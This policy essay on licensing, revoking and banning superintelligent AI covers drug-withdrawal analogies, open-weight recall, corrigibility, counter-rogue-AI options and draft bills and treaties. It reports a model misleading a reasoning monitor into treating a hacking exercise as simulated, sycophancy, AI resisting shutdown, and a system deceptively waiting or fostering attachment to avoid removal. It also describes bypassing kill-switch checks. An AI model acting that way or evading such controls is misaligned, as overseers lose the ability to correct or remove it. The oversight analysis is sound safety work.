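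The company's audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tested a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test, but expects other gaps remain. A regulator who approves the next stage because a model passed every test faces the same limitation, since the tests cover only situations that someone thought of.

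Evidence also has to remain valid as systems become more capable. In Gan's model, safety knowledge gained from one system reduces the hazard of every later one. Gan finds that the calculation becomes less conclusive if that knowledge loses value from one system to the next. The assumption that it keeps its value is close to the centre of the dispute over the first critical try, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect safety methods to stop working when a system becomes able to overpower people.

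The incidents give some support to each side. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning had generally become less common across its released models, and that more alignment training reduced it. This suggests developers can learn from one generation and improve the next. But Anthropic had seen milder forms of this behaviour in earlier models and had not realised how serious the consequences could be.

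In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, too, later information can change the meaning of results from an earlier stage. If a regulator had approved a further step in July because the incidents looked like operational failures, it would have relied on an interpretation that Anthropic abandoned within weeks. If the cap can only rise, the regulator cannot reverse an approval made on that basis.

### How small the steps can be

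The case for staged permission is that developers can gradually adjust limits on training compute, the number of copies running, the tools a system can use and its involvement in AI research. If each version is only slightly more capable than the last, lessons from the last one should mostly still apply, and the previous version can help monitor the new one. Regulators can make each step depend on test results, as in Bostrom's model of a launch that waits for them. If something goes wrong early, the system will probably be too weak to do irreparable damage, so people can correct the mistake and continue. After the 2026 incidents, for example, Anthropic added new tests, improved its monitoring and isolated its test environments more strongly.

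One objection is that developers can choose how much computing power to use but not how capable the resulting model will be. The AI Futures Project wants companies to have contingency plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected. A regulator might approve what looks like a small increase in capability and discover afterwards that it was a large one. Recursive self-improvement would make this more likely, because each model could speed up the development of the next.

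Using older models as monitors has a weakness too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the setting was simulated. The monitors caught the other incidents, and other kinds of monitor would have caught this one. But a superintelligent system would presumably be much better at persuading its overseers, and might do so on purpose.

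The strongest reason to think one step will remain too large is the argument about the first critical try. Even if each stage makes a system only 1% more capable, one of those stages may make it able to defeat the people who run it.

Small steps would still reduce the risk at the decisive stage, when a system first becomes able to win against its operators. Such a system would probably have poor odds, and its operators would have a better chance of stopping it than if it had jumped far ahead of them. But it might wait for better odds, in which case the next few stages would look successful while the danger grew. Even with small steps, a regulator couldn't tell which stage was the decisive one.

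Staged permission can't replace the confidence margin. While people can still reverse a step, they can reasonably accept weaker evidence and learn from the result. Once they can't be sure of reversing it, the developer should have to meet the standard for an irreversible decision, however small the step looks. A government should require developers to show, before each stage, that operators could remove the new system and return to the previous one. The first stage at which nobody can show this needs the full margin, even if every earlier stage has gone well.

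## Withdrawing permission after the verdict is overturned

A developer who says that people could remove a system has to show more than a working off switch. Revoking the permission and removing the system takes five steps, and the system stays in use if any of them fails.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Notice the new evidence | Nobody is looking for it, or only the developer can see it. |
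| Accept it | Scientists disagree about what it means, and the developer disputes it. |
| Order the withdrawal | The regulator lacks the legal power, or appeals take years. |
| Carry it out everywhere | Some copies are out of reach, or the system resists. |
| Replace what the system did | People can't manage without it and press for its return. |

If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding in time once the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed only 59% of the time. Even at 99% for each step, revocation fails about once in 20 attempts. Drug regulators go through these steps regularly and AI companies have begun to, so there is some evidence about which steps tend to fail.

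### How long it takes to withdraw a drug

The FDA expects to withdraw some of its accelerated approvals. These let a company sell a drug on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, but the company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or better. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues (2025) followed 167 such approvals for cancer treatments from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had become regular approvals, 34 were still pending, and 31 had been withdrawn after a median of 3.83 years.

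The delay seems to depend partly on whether the confirmatory trial had already begun when the FDA approved the drug. The median time to withdrawal was 3.81 years if it had and 7.31 years if it had not. The second figure comes from a handful of drugs, and the times varied widely, but it makes sense that a trial already under way would produce evidence sooner. A government that clears a superintelligent system should therefore want the studies that could overturn its verdict to begin before the system is in use.

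Companies have little reason to hurry with such studies. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many of the studies companies owe the FDA after approval are behind schedule or overdue. In a companion paper on the cancer drugs, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that confirmatory trials of the most beneficial drugs tended to finish soonest. They advise doctors to treat a late trial as a warning. A regulator could treat a developer's late safety report the same way.

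Withdrawals appear to have become faster. In *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022) give a median time from approval to withdrawal of 10.4 years for drugs approved in the programme's first decade, 9.7 for the second and 3.5 for the third. They work for the drug company Amgen, and they credit part of the improvement to the FDA's efforts. But some of it arises because the data end in 2021 and so leave out later withdrawals. If the FDA approved a drug in 2018 and withdraws it in 2028, that ten-year delay isn't counted.

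Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long the middle steps can take. The FDA approved it in 2011 after a trial with 463 women, according to *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023). Results from the confirmatory trial, with 1,708 women, came in 2019, three years late. Of the women given the drug, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those given a placebo, and their babies were no healthier. The FDA's advisers still split nine to seven on whether to withdraw it. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. Both sides then claimed support from a new analysis of several trials. At the hearing in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to one for withdrawal, and the final order came in April 2023.

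It took about eight years to get the evidence and four more to act on it. The manufacturer had asked for a delay so that patients could finish their courses and it could use up its stock. The FDA refused in its final decision, although it acknowledged that some of the drug was already in circulation.

Congress had by then given the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure. The agency first used it on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug it had approved in February 2021 and withdrew in February 2024. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, count this as only the third accelerated approval that the FDA itself had withdrawn, after Avastin and Makena. In the other cases, the manufacturers agreed to withdraw. Pink Sheet's *Oncopeptides’ Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures* reports that Pepaxto went from proposal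 to final order in seven months, the shortest of the three, so a better law can evidently shorten the process.

Even a final order may leave the product on sale. On 30 September 2026, the FDA withdrew its approval of Zepzelca for patients whose lung cancer had grown despite chemotherapy, because a trial had failed to show that it helped them live longer. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) explains that the drug is still approved as a maintenance treatment, so pharmacies still stock it. But doctors don't always wait for an order. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research on similar cancer drugs, whose use fell after negative trial results.

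These delays probably overstate how slowly a government would act in an emergency. Most of the cancer drugs in the 31 withdrawals had failed to show a benefit or still lacked the promised data, and only ten cases involved worries about safety, efficacy or both. A regulator would presumably move faster against a system that was killing people. The Makena case is a better guide to what happens when the evidence is disputed and a company earns money while the dispute lasts.

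### Withdrawing an AI model

AI companies can be much quicker. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The formal tests looked good, and a small group of users liked the update, so the company went ahead.
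- The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April.
- By Sunday, the problem was clear. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm.
- On Monday, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode lasted five days, compared with a median of nearly four years for the cancer drugs. OpenAI controlled every copy, still had the old version, could see complaints as they came in, and had no strong reason to defend the update. A government could not count on any of these advantages with a superintelligent system. Even under these conditions, the rollback took a day because the company wanted to keep its service stable. A large model's weights could leave a data centre much faster than that.

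The last step later failed with the same model. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a notice period (Willison, 2025). Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, in a post with 10,000 upvotes. By 12 August, OpenAI had restored the model for all paying users.

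OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). But the company kept the model available to developers through its API (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o as a product decision rather than for safety reasons, and it would surely have resisted the protest if the model had been dangerous. But the users who wanted GPT-4o back had lost a writing partner or a confidant, and they already had a replacement. A hospital or a tax office that had lost its main system would press harder to get it back. A superintelligent system with the goal of staying in use could also encourage users to become attached to it.

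In the European Union, a regulator can already order a withdrawal. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request milder measures if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole Union. Its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any request. Although the Act uses the word "request", Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a power to require these measures, and calls withdrawal or recall the most extreme case.

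Article 93 helps only with the third step. The AI Office has to find the evidence, and can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to do so. The provider has to carry out the removal. A provider that left the European market could keep running the model elsewhere. The dialogue is sensible for an ordinary fault, but it would take time that people might not have if the model were copying itself.

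### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a model on its own machines can stop serving it. But published weights are a file of numbers that anyone with a copy can run on suitable hardware with ordinary software, without any further contact with the company. The company can delete its own download page, but it has no way to switch off copies on other people's machines, and it may not know who has them.

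Drugs are easier to recall than model weights because patients use them up. The Makena in circulation in April 2023 would run out or expire, whereas a file of weights lasts indefinitely, and its owner can share copies and keep the original. A drug recall that reaches 99.9% of the packets is a success. But if 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them delete it, ten people still have it, and any one of them can supply the other 9,990 again.

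Developers could include code that checks a server for permission before the model runs, but anyone with the weights can run them using software without that check. They can also retrain the model, which might remove any trained tendency to obey shutdown orders. Hardware controls could limit what people did with the copies, but the copies would still exist. If the Commission ordered the recall of an open-weight model under Article 93, the provider could comply fully and still leave almost all the copies in place.

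### When a system accepts shutdown

In all these cases, the product itself has no interest in whether people remove it. A superintelligent system might. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a way to build a corrigible system, which would work normally until someone pressed a shutdown button. Such a system should

- shut down when someone presses the button,
- not try to prevent people from pressing it,
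- not press it itself or manipulate people into doing so, and
- make sure that any systems it builds also obey the button.

These conditions are surprisingly hard to meet together. A system that values its work more than being shut down has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, while one that values shutdown more has a reason to get someone to press it. One proposal adjusts the system's rewards so that it expects to do equally well either way. This removes the reason to interfere, but the system then has no reason to keep the button working or to give one to its successors. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all the conditions, and called the problem wide open.

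Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) were more hopeful. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Let U be the value of the action to the person. The person knows U, but the robot doesn't. If the robot wants whatever the person wants, then waiting is better than the best of its other choices by

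E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot leaves its off switch alone because it can learn from the person's decision whether the action is a good idea. The value of waiting for that decision is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's theory, so it can't be negative.

But people make mistakes, and the robot has to allow for that. Suppose a good action is worth 10 to the person, a bad one is worth -20, and the person makes the wrong choice at the same rate in both cases.

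| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which the robot should ignore the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The robot accepts shutdown as long as it wants what the person wants, is unsure what that is, and thinks the person is a good enough judge. All three conditions are less likely to hold for a superintelligent system. It would probably be more confident than a weaker system about what people want, with some justification, and it would have a lower opinion of human judgement. This might be harmless if the system shared people's goals, because it would overrule them only to their benefit. But if its training had given it the wrong goals, it would have no reason to treat a shutdown order as useful information or to care why a person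 gave it.

The game is still useful because it describes a system designers can aim for, one that remains unsure what people want and treats their objections as evidence. But an inspector can't use it to determine whether a particular system is like that. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), researchers have already observed AI systems that resist shutdown.

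### Fighting a system that has escaped

If a system resisted shutdown and had spread beyond its developer's machines, governments would have to remove it by force. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Where it would be impossible, the only useful preparation is to limit what the system could attack.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three options, looking for one that the United States could use alone, worldwide and at short notice.

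One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, because the electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150. A metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and the large data centres that might be the main targets may be especially well shielded. The pulse would damage the power grid more, and people would need the grid to keep fighting. Other nuclear states might also think they were under attack and retaliate.

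Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the directory expired. But people need the names far more than an AI system does, since it could use the numbers directly. Physical disconnection would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise that search without the internet.

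The last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some could multiply and use up the computing power it needs. Others could hunt it down and delete it. The hunters would have an advantage because their owners could give them whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer considers this the most promising option, though highly speculative. A hunter independent enough to win might be too independent to control, in which case people would have replaced one rogue system with another.

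Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that prevention is therefore essential. This conclusion doesn't cover local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, or anything that requires long negotiations with other countries, because Vermeer deliberately leaves them out. Those are the measures most likely to work early on. Still, the paper does show that governments shouldn't expect to improvise a global removal in a crisis. Vermeer recommends that they plan and coordinate beforehand. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues for detailed emergency protocols.

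The first step of revocation could also fail in such a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was responsible. If officials can't tell whose system is attacking, they don't know which permission to withdraw or which government to call.

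### Building the means to halt in advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to prepare on a much larger scale. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional machinery the world would need to stop dangerous AI development whenever it decided to. Governments would have to know where the advanced chips are, be able to check what people are using them for, and have agreed plans for an emergency. Barnett and Scher want this to lead to a Halt, a global moratorium that would last until the field had justified confidence that it could continue without catastrophe. They think that might take decades.

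Barnett and Scher argue that people who doubt the need for a Halt should still want the Off Switch, since it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop. This is mostly persuasive, as a country that never expects to evacuate its capital may still want to know how. But the Off Switch has drawbacks even if nobody uses it. They list slower benefits from AI and difficulty of implementation, and they rate the danger of a harmful permanent regime as medium, higher than the other dangers in this scenario. Dean Ball fears the same danger, a global body with unchecked power.

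The Off Switch would mainly control developers. It could stop a company from training the next model, and it would probably help officials remove an existing one, because a system that needs many advanced chips is hard to hide if governments know where the chips are. It would help much less against a system that could run on ordinary computers. The Off Switch might take years to build, so a government that wants to rely on it would have to finish it before lifting a ban.

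### Why the failures come together

Suppose the safety verdict on a superintelligent system has a 5% chance of being wrong, and attempts to withdraw such a system fail 1% of the time. The chance of being left with an unsafe system that nobody can remove seems to be 5% of 1%, or one in 2,000. A government might consider that risk tolerable.

The multiplication is valid only if removal fails 1% of the time *when the verdict is wrong*. The verdict was that the system is safe and controllable. If scientists overturn it because the system is not controllable, the shutdown procedure may not work either, so revocation is least reliable when people most need it. If removal fails half the time in those cases, the remaining risk is 2.5%, or 50 times the first figure.

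Rehearsing the shutdown would not reveal the problem. A company might rehearse every month and succeed 99 times in 100, but if its systems are controllable, it has measured only how often removal fails when the verdict is right. Averaging the failure rate across right and wrong verdicts also understates the risk. If the verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, and removal fails 1% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, then removal fails about 3.5% of the time overall. Multiplying that average by the 5% chance of a wrong verdict gives a risk of about 0.17%, less than a tenth of the true figure of 2.5% (5% times 50%).

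The mistake also lowers the confidence a government will require. In the earlier example, a safe system brings a gain of 100 and an unsafe one brings a loss of 1,000, or a loss of 100 if operators shut it down early.

| How often removal fails if the system is unsafe | Risk left after a 5% chance of error | Average loss if the system is unsafe | Confidence needed to beat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
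| 1% | 0.05% | 109 | 52% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 550 | 85% |
| 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 91% |

A government that trusts that it can remove a system after revoking permission would approve one it thought only slightly more likely to be safe than not. If removal actually fails half the time, the government should have required an 85% chance that the system was safe.

One objection is that scientists can overturn a verdict for reasons unrelated to control. They might discover that the system gives bad medical advice, but its operators could probably still switch it off. If half of all wrong verdicts are like that, the remaining risk falls from 2.5% to about 1.3%, which is still about 25 times the naive figure. Another objection is that a 50% chance of removal failing may be too pessimistic. A system that has only just become uncontrollable might be unable to prevent its removal, particularly if people notice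 early. Nobody knows the real number, but the argument only requires that removal fails much more often when the verdict on control is wrong.

### Safeguards outside the system

The best reply is that people can stop a system without its cooperation. A guard can open a circuit breaker whether or not the system is corrigible. Chips that stop working unless an official renews their authorisation every week would also work without the system's cooperation, and they have the further advantage of stopping the system if nobody acts. If a safeguard like this failed only one time in ten, however hostile the system, it would cut the remaining risk from 2.5% to 0.25%.

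That requires the safeguard to fail independently of the ordinary shutdown procedure. If it fails in half of the cases where the shutdown has failed, the risk is still 1.25%. A safeguard can lose its independence in several ways. The system may have written the software that controls the breaker, or may be able to persuade the guard not to open it. The officials who renew the authorisation may depend on the system for their information. A monitor that reads the system's own reasoning is a poor safeguard for the same reason, as Anthropic found when Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled such a monitor.

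People can remove some of these connections in advance. They can keep the breaker free of software, let only people who never deal with the system operate it, and maintain a manual fallback so that shutting the system down is less disruptive. They can also have skilled attackers try to defeat the arrangement. If human attackers succeed, a superintelligent system surely would. If they fail, that is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a more capable system would fail too.

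Another kind of outside safeguard would protect people from the system even if nobody could remove it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from attack by a superintelligence. The essay points out that such protection would also work against a rogue state or a company with an obedient superintelligence, and would make even published weights less dangerous. This is more hopeful than Vermeer's conclusion but compatible with it, because defences built over years can be much better than those improvised in a week.

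The reply therefore works for safeguards that already exist and that people have tested against an opponent. It doesn't work for an off switch that relies on the system's good behaviour, or for a global halt that governments have yet to build. If a developer can offer only those, a government should calculate the required confidence as if revocation were impossible, which in the example raises it from 52% to 91%.

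## What bans and draft treaties say about lifting and restoring a prohibition

Since lawmakers can't rely on revoking permission later, they have good reason to write a ban that is hard to lift too early and easy to restore. Existing bills and draft agreements differ widely in what ends the restriction, who decides, and whether it can be restored.

### Bans with no end date

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office earlier that month, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The permanent ban omits the condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, so building a superintelligent system would be a crime even if scientists had long agreed that it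 would be safe.

Sanders and Casar also define superintelligence more broadly than the Statement does. Their definition covers any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", any system that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

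The sponsors argue that the industry can't be left to judge the danger for itself. Sanders told reporters that if AI leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. Casar added that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some people inside the industry agree. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Scholz called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is a weaker claim than saying it should be permanent.

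A similar British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that ControlAI, a campaign group, wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. Its first stated purpose is to "achieve and maintain" effective prevention, which suggests that ControlAI had no end date in mind. The group also wants the government to monitor and restrict the precursors of superintelligence and to begin negotiating an international agreement.

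Sobel argues that Britain should treat superintelligence as a national security priority, and that every delay in international talks makes loss of control more likely. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined but was still considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. The American bill was also unlikely to pass, and it will lapse if it has not passed by the time the present Congress ends in January 2027.

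### How a permanent ban ends

While a permanent ban is in force, a mistaken scientific verdict cannot lift it, and developers gain nothing by influencing a survey. But "permanent" in a statute means only that the law has no expiry date. Congress can repeal any law it has passed, and the British Parliament cannot bind its successors. The legal procedure for repeal would be the same whether a later majority acted because the evidence of safety had become very strong, because a rival country seemed close to building a superintelligence, or because the industry had helped elect enough friendly legislators.

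If each two-year Congress had a 5% chance of repealing the ban, the chance of repeal would be about 40% within 20 years and about 72% within 50. The 5% figure is invented, but a permanent ban has to survive many elections, and the legislators who finally repeal it may know nothing about the reasons for it.

A ban with a scientific condition is no safer from repeal than a permanent one, since legislators can abolish the condition along with the ban. But the condition gives them a standard, and opponents of repeal can point out that the evidence doesn't meet it. With a permanent ban, people who come to doubt it have to invent a standard at the time, possibly during a race to build superintelligence. A permanent ban could still last longer in practice, because repeal in the United States normally needs both houses of Congress and the president, whereas one favourable report might be enough to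 meet a consensus condition.

Lawmakers could keep the ban permanent and require a published safety assessment before any vote on repeal. A later legislature could drop this requirement by an ordinary vote, but it would have to do so openly. Constitutional protection would be harder to remove. Sweden, for example, requires two parliamentary votes with an election in between to amend its constitution.

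Repeal could also remove the means of correcting a mistake. If Congress repealed the whole Act, the agency would lose its power to supervise the destruction of a superintelligent system. If scientists later changed their minds, officials might need a new law before they could order anyone to remove such a system.

### Pauses that end when a government has acted

The same Act would pause advanced AI only until the new agency is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

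This is easier to verify than a scientific consensus, because anyone can see whether an agency has published its rules. But published rules don't show that the systems are safe. An administration could shorten the pause by writing weak rules quickly, or prolong it by leaving them unfinished. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, so this is a practical worry for the sponsors as well as their opponents.

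Sanders had introduced another bill in March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its findings quote the Statement's words about "broad scientific consensus", but scientists have no role in ending the moratorium. Companies could not build or upgrade AI data centres until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten the future of humanity, among other things,
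- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and
- new data centres meet conditions on electricity bills, the environment, local consent, subsidies and union jobs.

One of these laws would also have to expressly terminate the moratorium. The moratorium therefore can't end by accident, which avoids an argument over whether Congress has done enough to end it. But the rest of the list is less binding than it looks, because a later Congress could expressly terminate the moratorium without doing anything else on the list.

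The moratorium would be a poor substitute for a ban on superintelligence. Companies could still train whatever their existing data centres allowed. The moratorium could also end while most scientists thought superintelligence was dangerous, or a dispute in Congress over electricity bills could keep it in place after they all thought superintelligence was safe. That is reasonable for a law about data centres, but this bill, the first to quote the Statement, kept little of the Statement's condition.

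### Objections about breadth

Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI systems that people already use. Besides superintelligence itself, the Act would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, defined as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate such research and hack into computers. Schlangen also objects that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

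He is right that the wording is very broad. His more general complaint, that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, is weaker, because a law that applies only after harm has occurred is no use if the harm is irreversible. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but a court would apply the Act's definitions, whatever its sponsors had intended.

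If the law is broad enough to make popular products illegal, their users will press for its repeal, and they might end the ban on superintelligence too. The law could also stop useful safety work, including the AI-assisted alignment research on which Christiano's hopes partly depend. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, but it did not endorse the ban and called for a more measured approach.

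Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that such self-improvement should not go unabated "until we have better control on the situation". A narrower bill would address part of the objection, but it would still need an exit condition, and "better control" is an even vaguer standard than scientific consensus.

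### An international halt with movable limits

A ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, and describe it as a practical version of the prohibition in the Statement.

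Their agreement would limit the total number of calculations used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Unrestricted |

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (about half a million dollars' worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, including some research on AI algorithms, because better algorithms would otherwise allow increasingly dangerous systems under a fixed limit on computing power. If algorithms made training three times as efficient every year, for instance, after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start.

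The halt would last until people had developed and put in place proper safeguards, potentially for decades. The conditions for ending it include an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project that would develop AI with due caution. The consensus condition is close to the Statement's. It concerns methods rather than a finished system, so it still depends on evidence from weaker systems applying to stronger ones. However, a single global project would help prevent the race that Tan's model predicts if a ban ends for every developer on the same day.

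An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. They want few parties to be involved in changing the agreement, so that it can be changed quickly. The coalition could adjust the training limits after the agreement took effect, so it could relax the halt a little and then tighten it again. This would be an advantage if scientists revised a verdict. But the two governments could also loosen the limits quickly, and people in every other country would share the risk.

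### What earlier treaties offer as a model

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) examines how such an agreement should end, a subject that has received little attention. Finke assumes that NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI. He calls any condition for raising the limit a *relaxation condition*, and a relaxation condition that ends the agreement for good a *termination condition*.

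Finke surveys nine treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None includes a condition for ending the treaty once the danger has passed. Most of their exit clauses cover a country that wants to leave even though the treaty has not achieved its aim. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, for example, allowed a country to withdraw if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. A ban on superintelligence that ended once scientists reached a consensus would therefore have no precedent among these treaties.

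The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. It has also left the Paris climate agreement twice, rejoining in between. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a minimum term of about 14 years, after which any one country could end it for everyone by giving notice. Japan gave notice after several parties had broken the treaty or evaded its spirit.

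The Biological Weapons Convention has no time limit, and no member has ever used its exit clause. This does not show that the permanent ban has succeeded, because a signatory can secretly break a treaty that remains in force, as Boris Yeltsin admitted Moscow had done.

A treaty without an exit clause can still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree, and a country can sometimes withdraw because of a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a country might make this argument if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories in AI.

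### Scoring the conditions for relaxation

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, listed here in the order Finke would weight them, heaviest first. *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks whether people have dealt with the risks, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safe. *Preservation of sovereignty* means countries keep a plausible way out if they change their minds, since otherwise they may cheat or refuse to join. *Verifiability* means everyone can tell when the condition has been met. *Precedent* is whether something similar has worked before.

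| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
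| Parties specify the condition later | Not scored | Not scored | High | Medium |

The scores are one author's judgement, and some are debatable. The "medium" accuracy score for an absence of incidents seems generous, since Finke says a good record under the restrictions may not carry over to AI development without them. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause incidents on purpose. A fixed time limit gives companies a date to prepare for, so they could have chips and staff ready to race when it arrives.

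Finke uses *preparedness* to cover safety research, society's ability to cope with AI, and expert consensus. Countries could appoint a council of experts and relax the restrictions only with its approval. They could ask the council, for example, how likely unrestricted AI would be to cause human extinction over the next 25 years. As Finke words the rule, countries would end the agreement if the risk was substantially *lower* with it than without it, which must be the wrong way round. The mistake is harmless in a workshop paper, but a treaty with the same wording would require its members to end a ban that was substantially reducing the risk.

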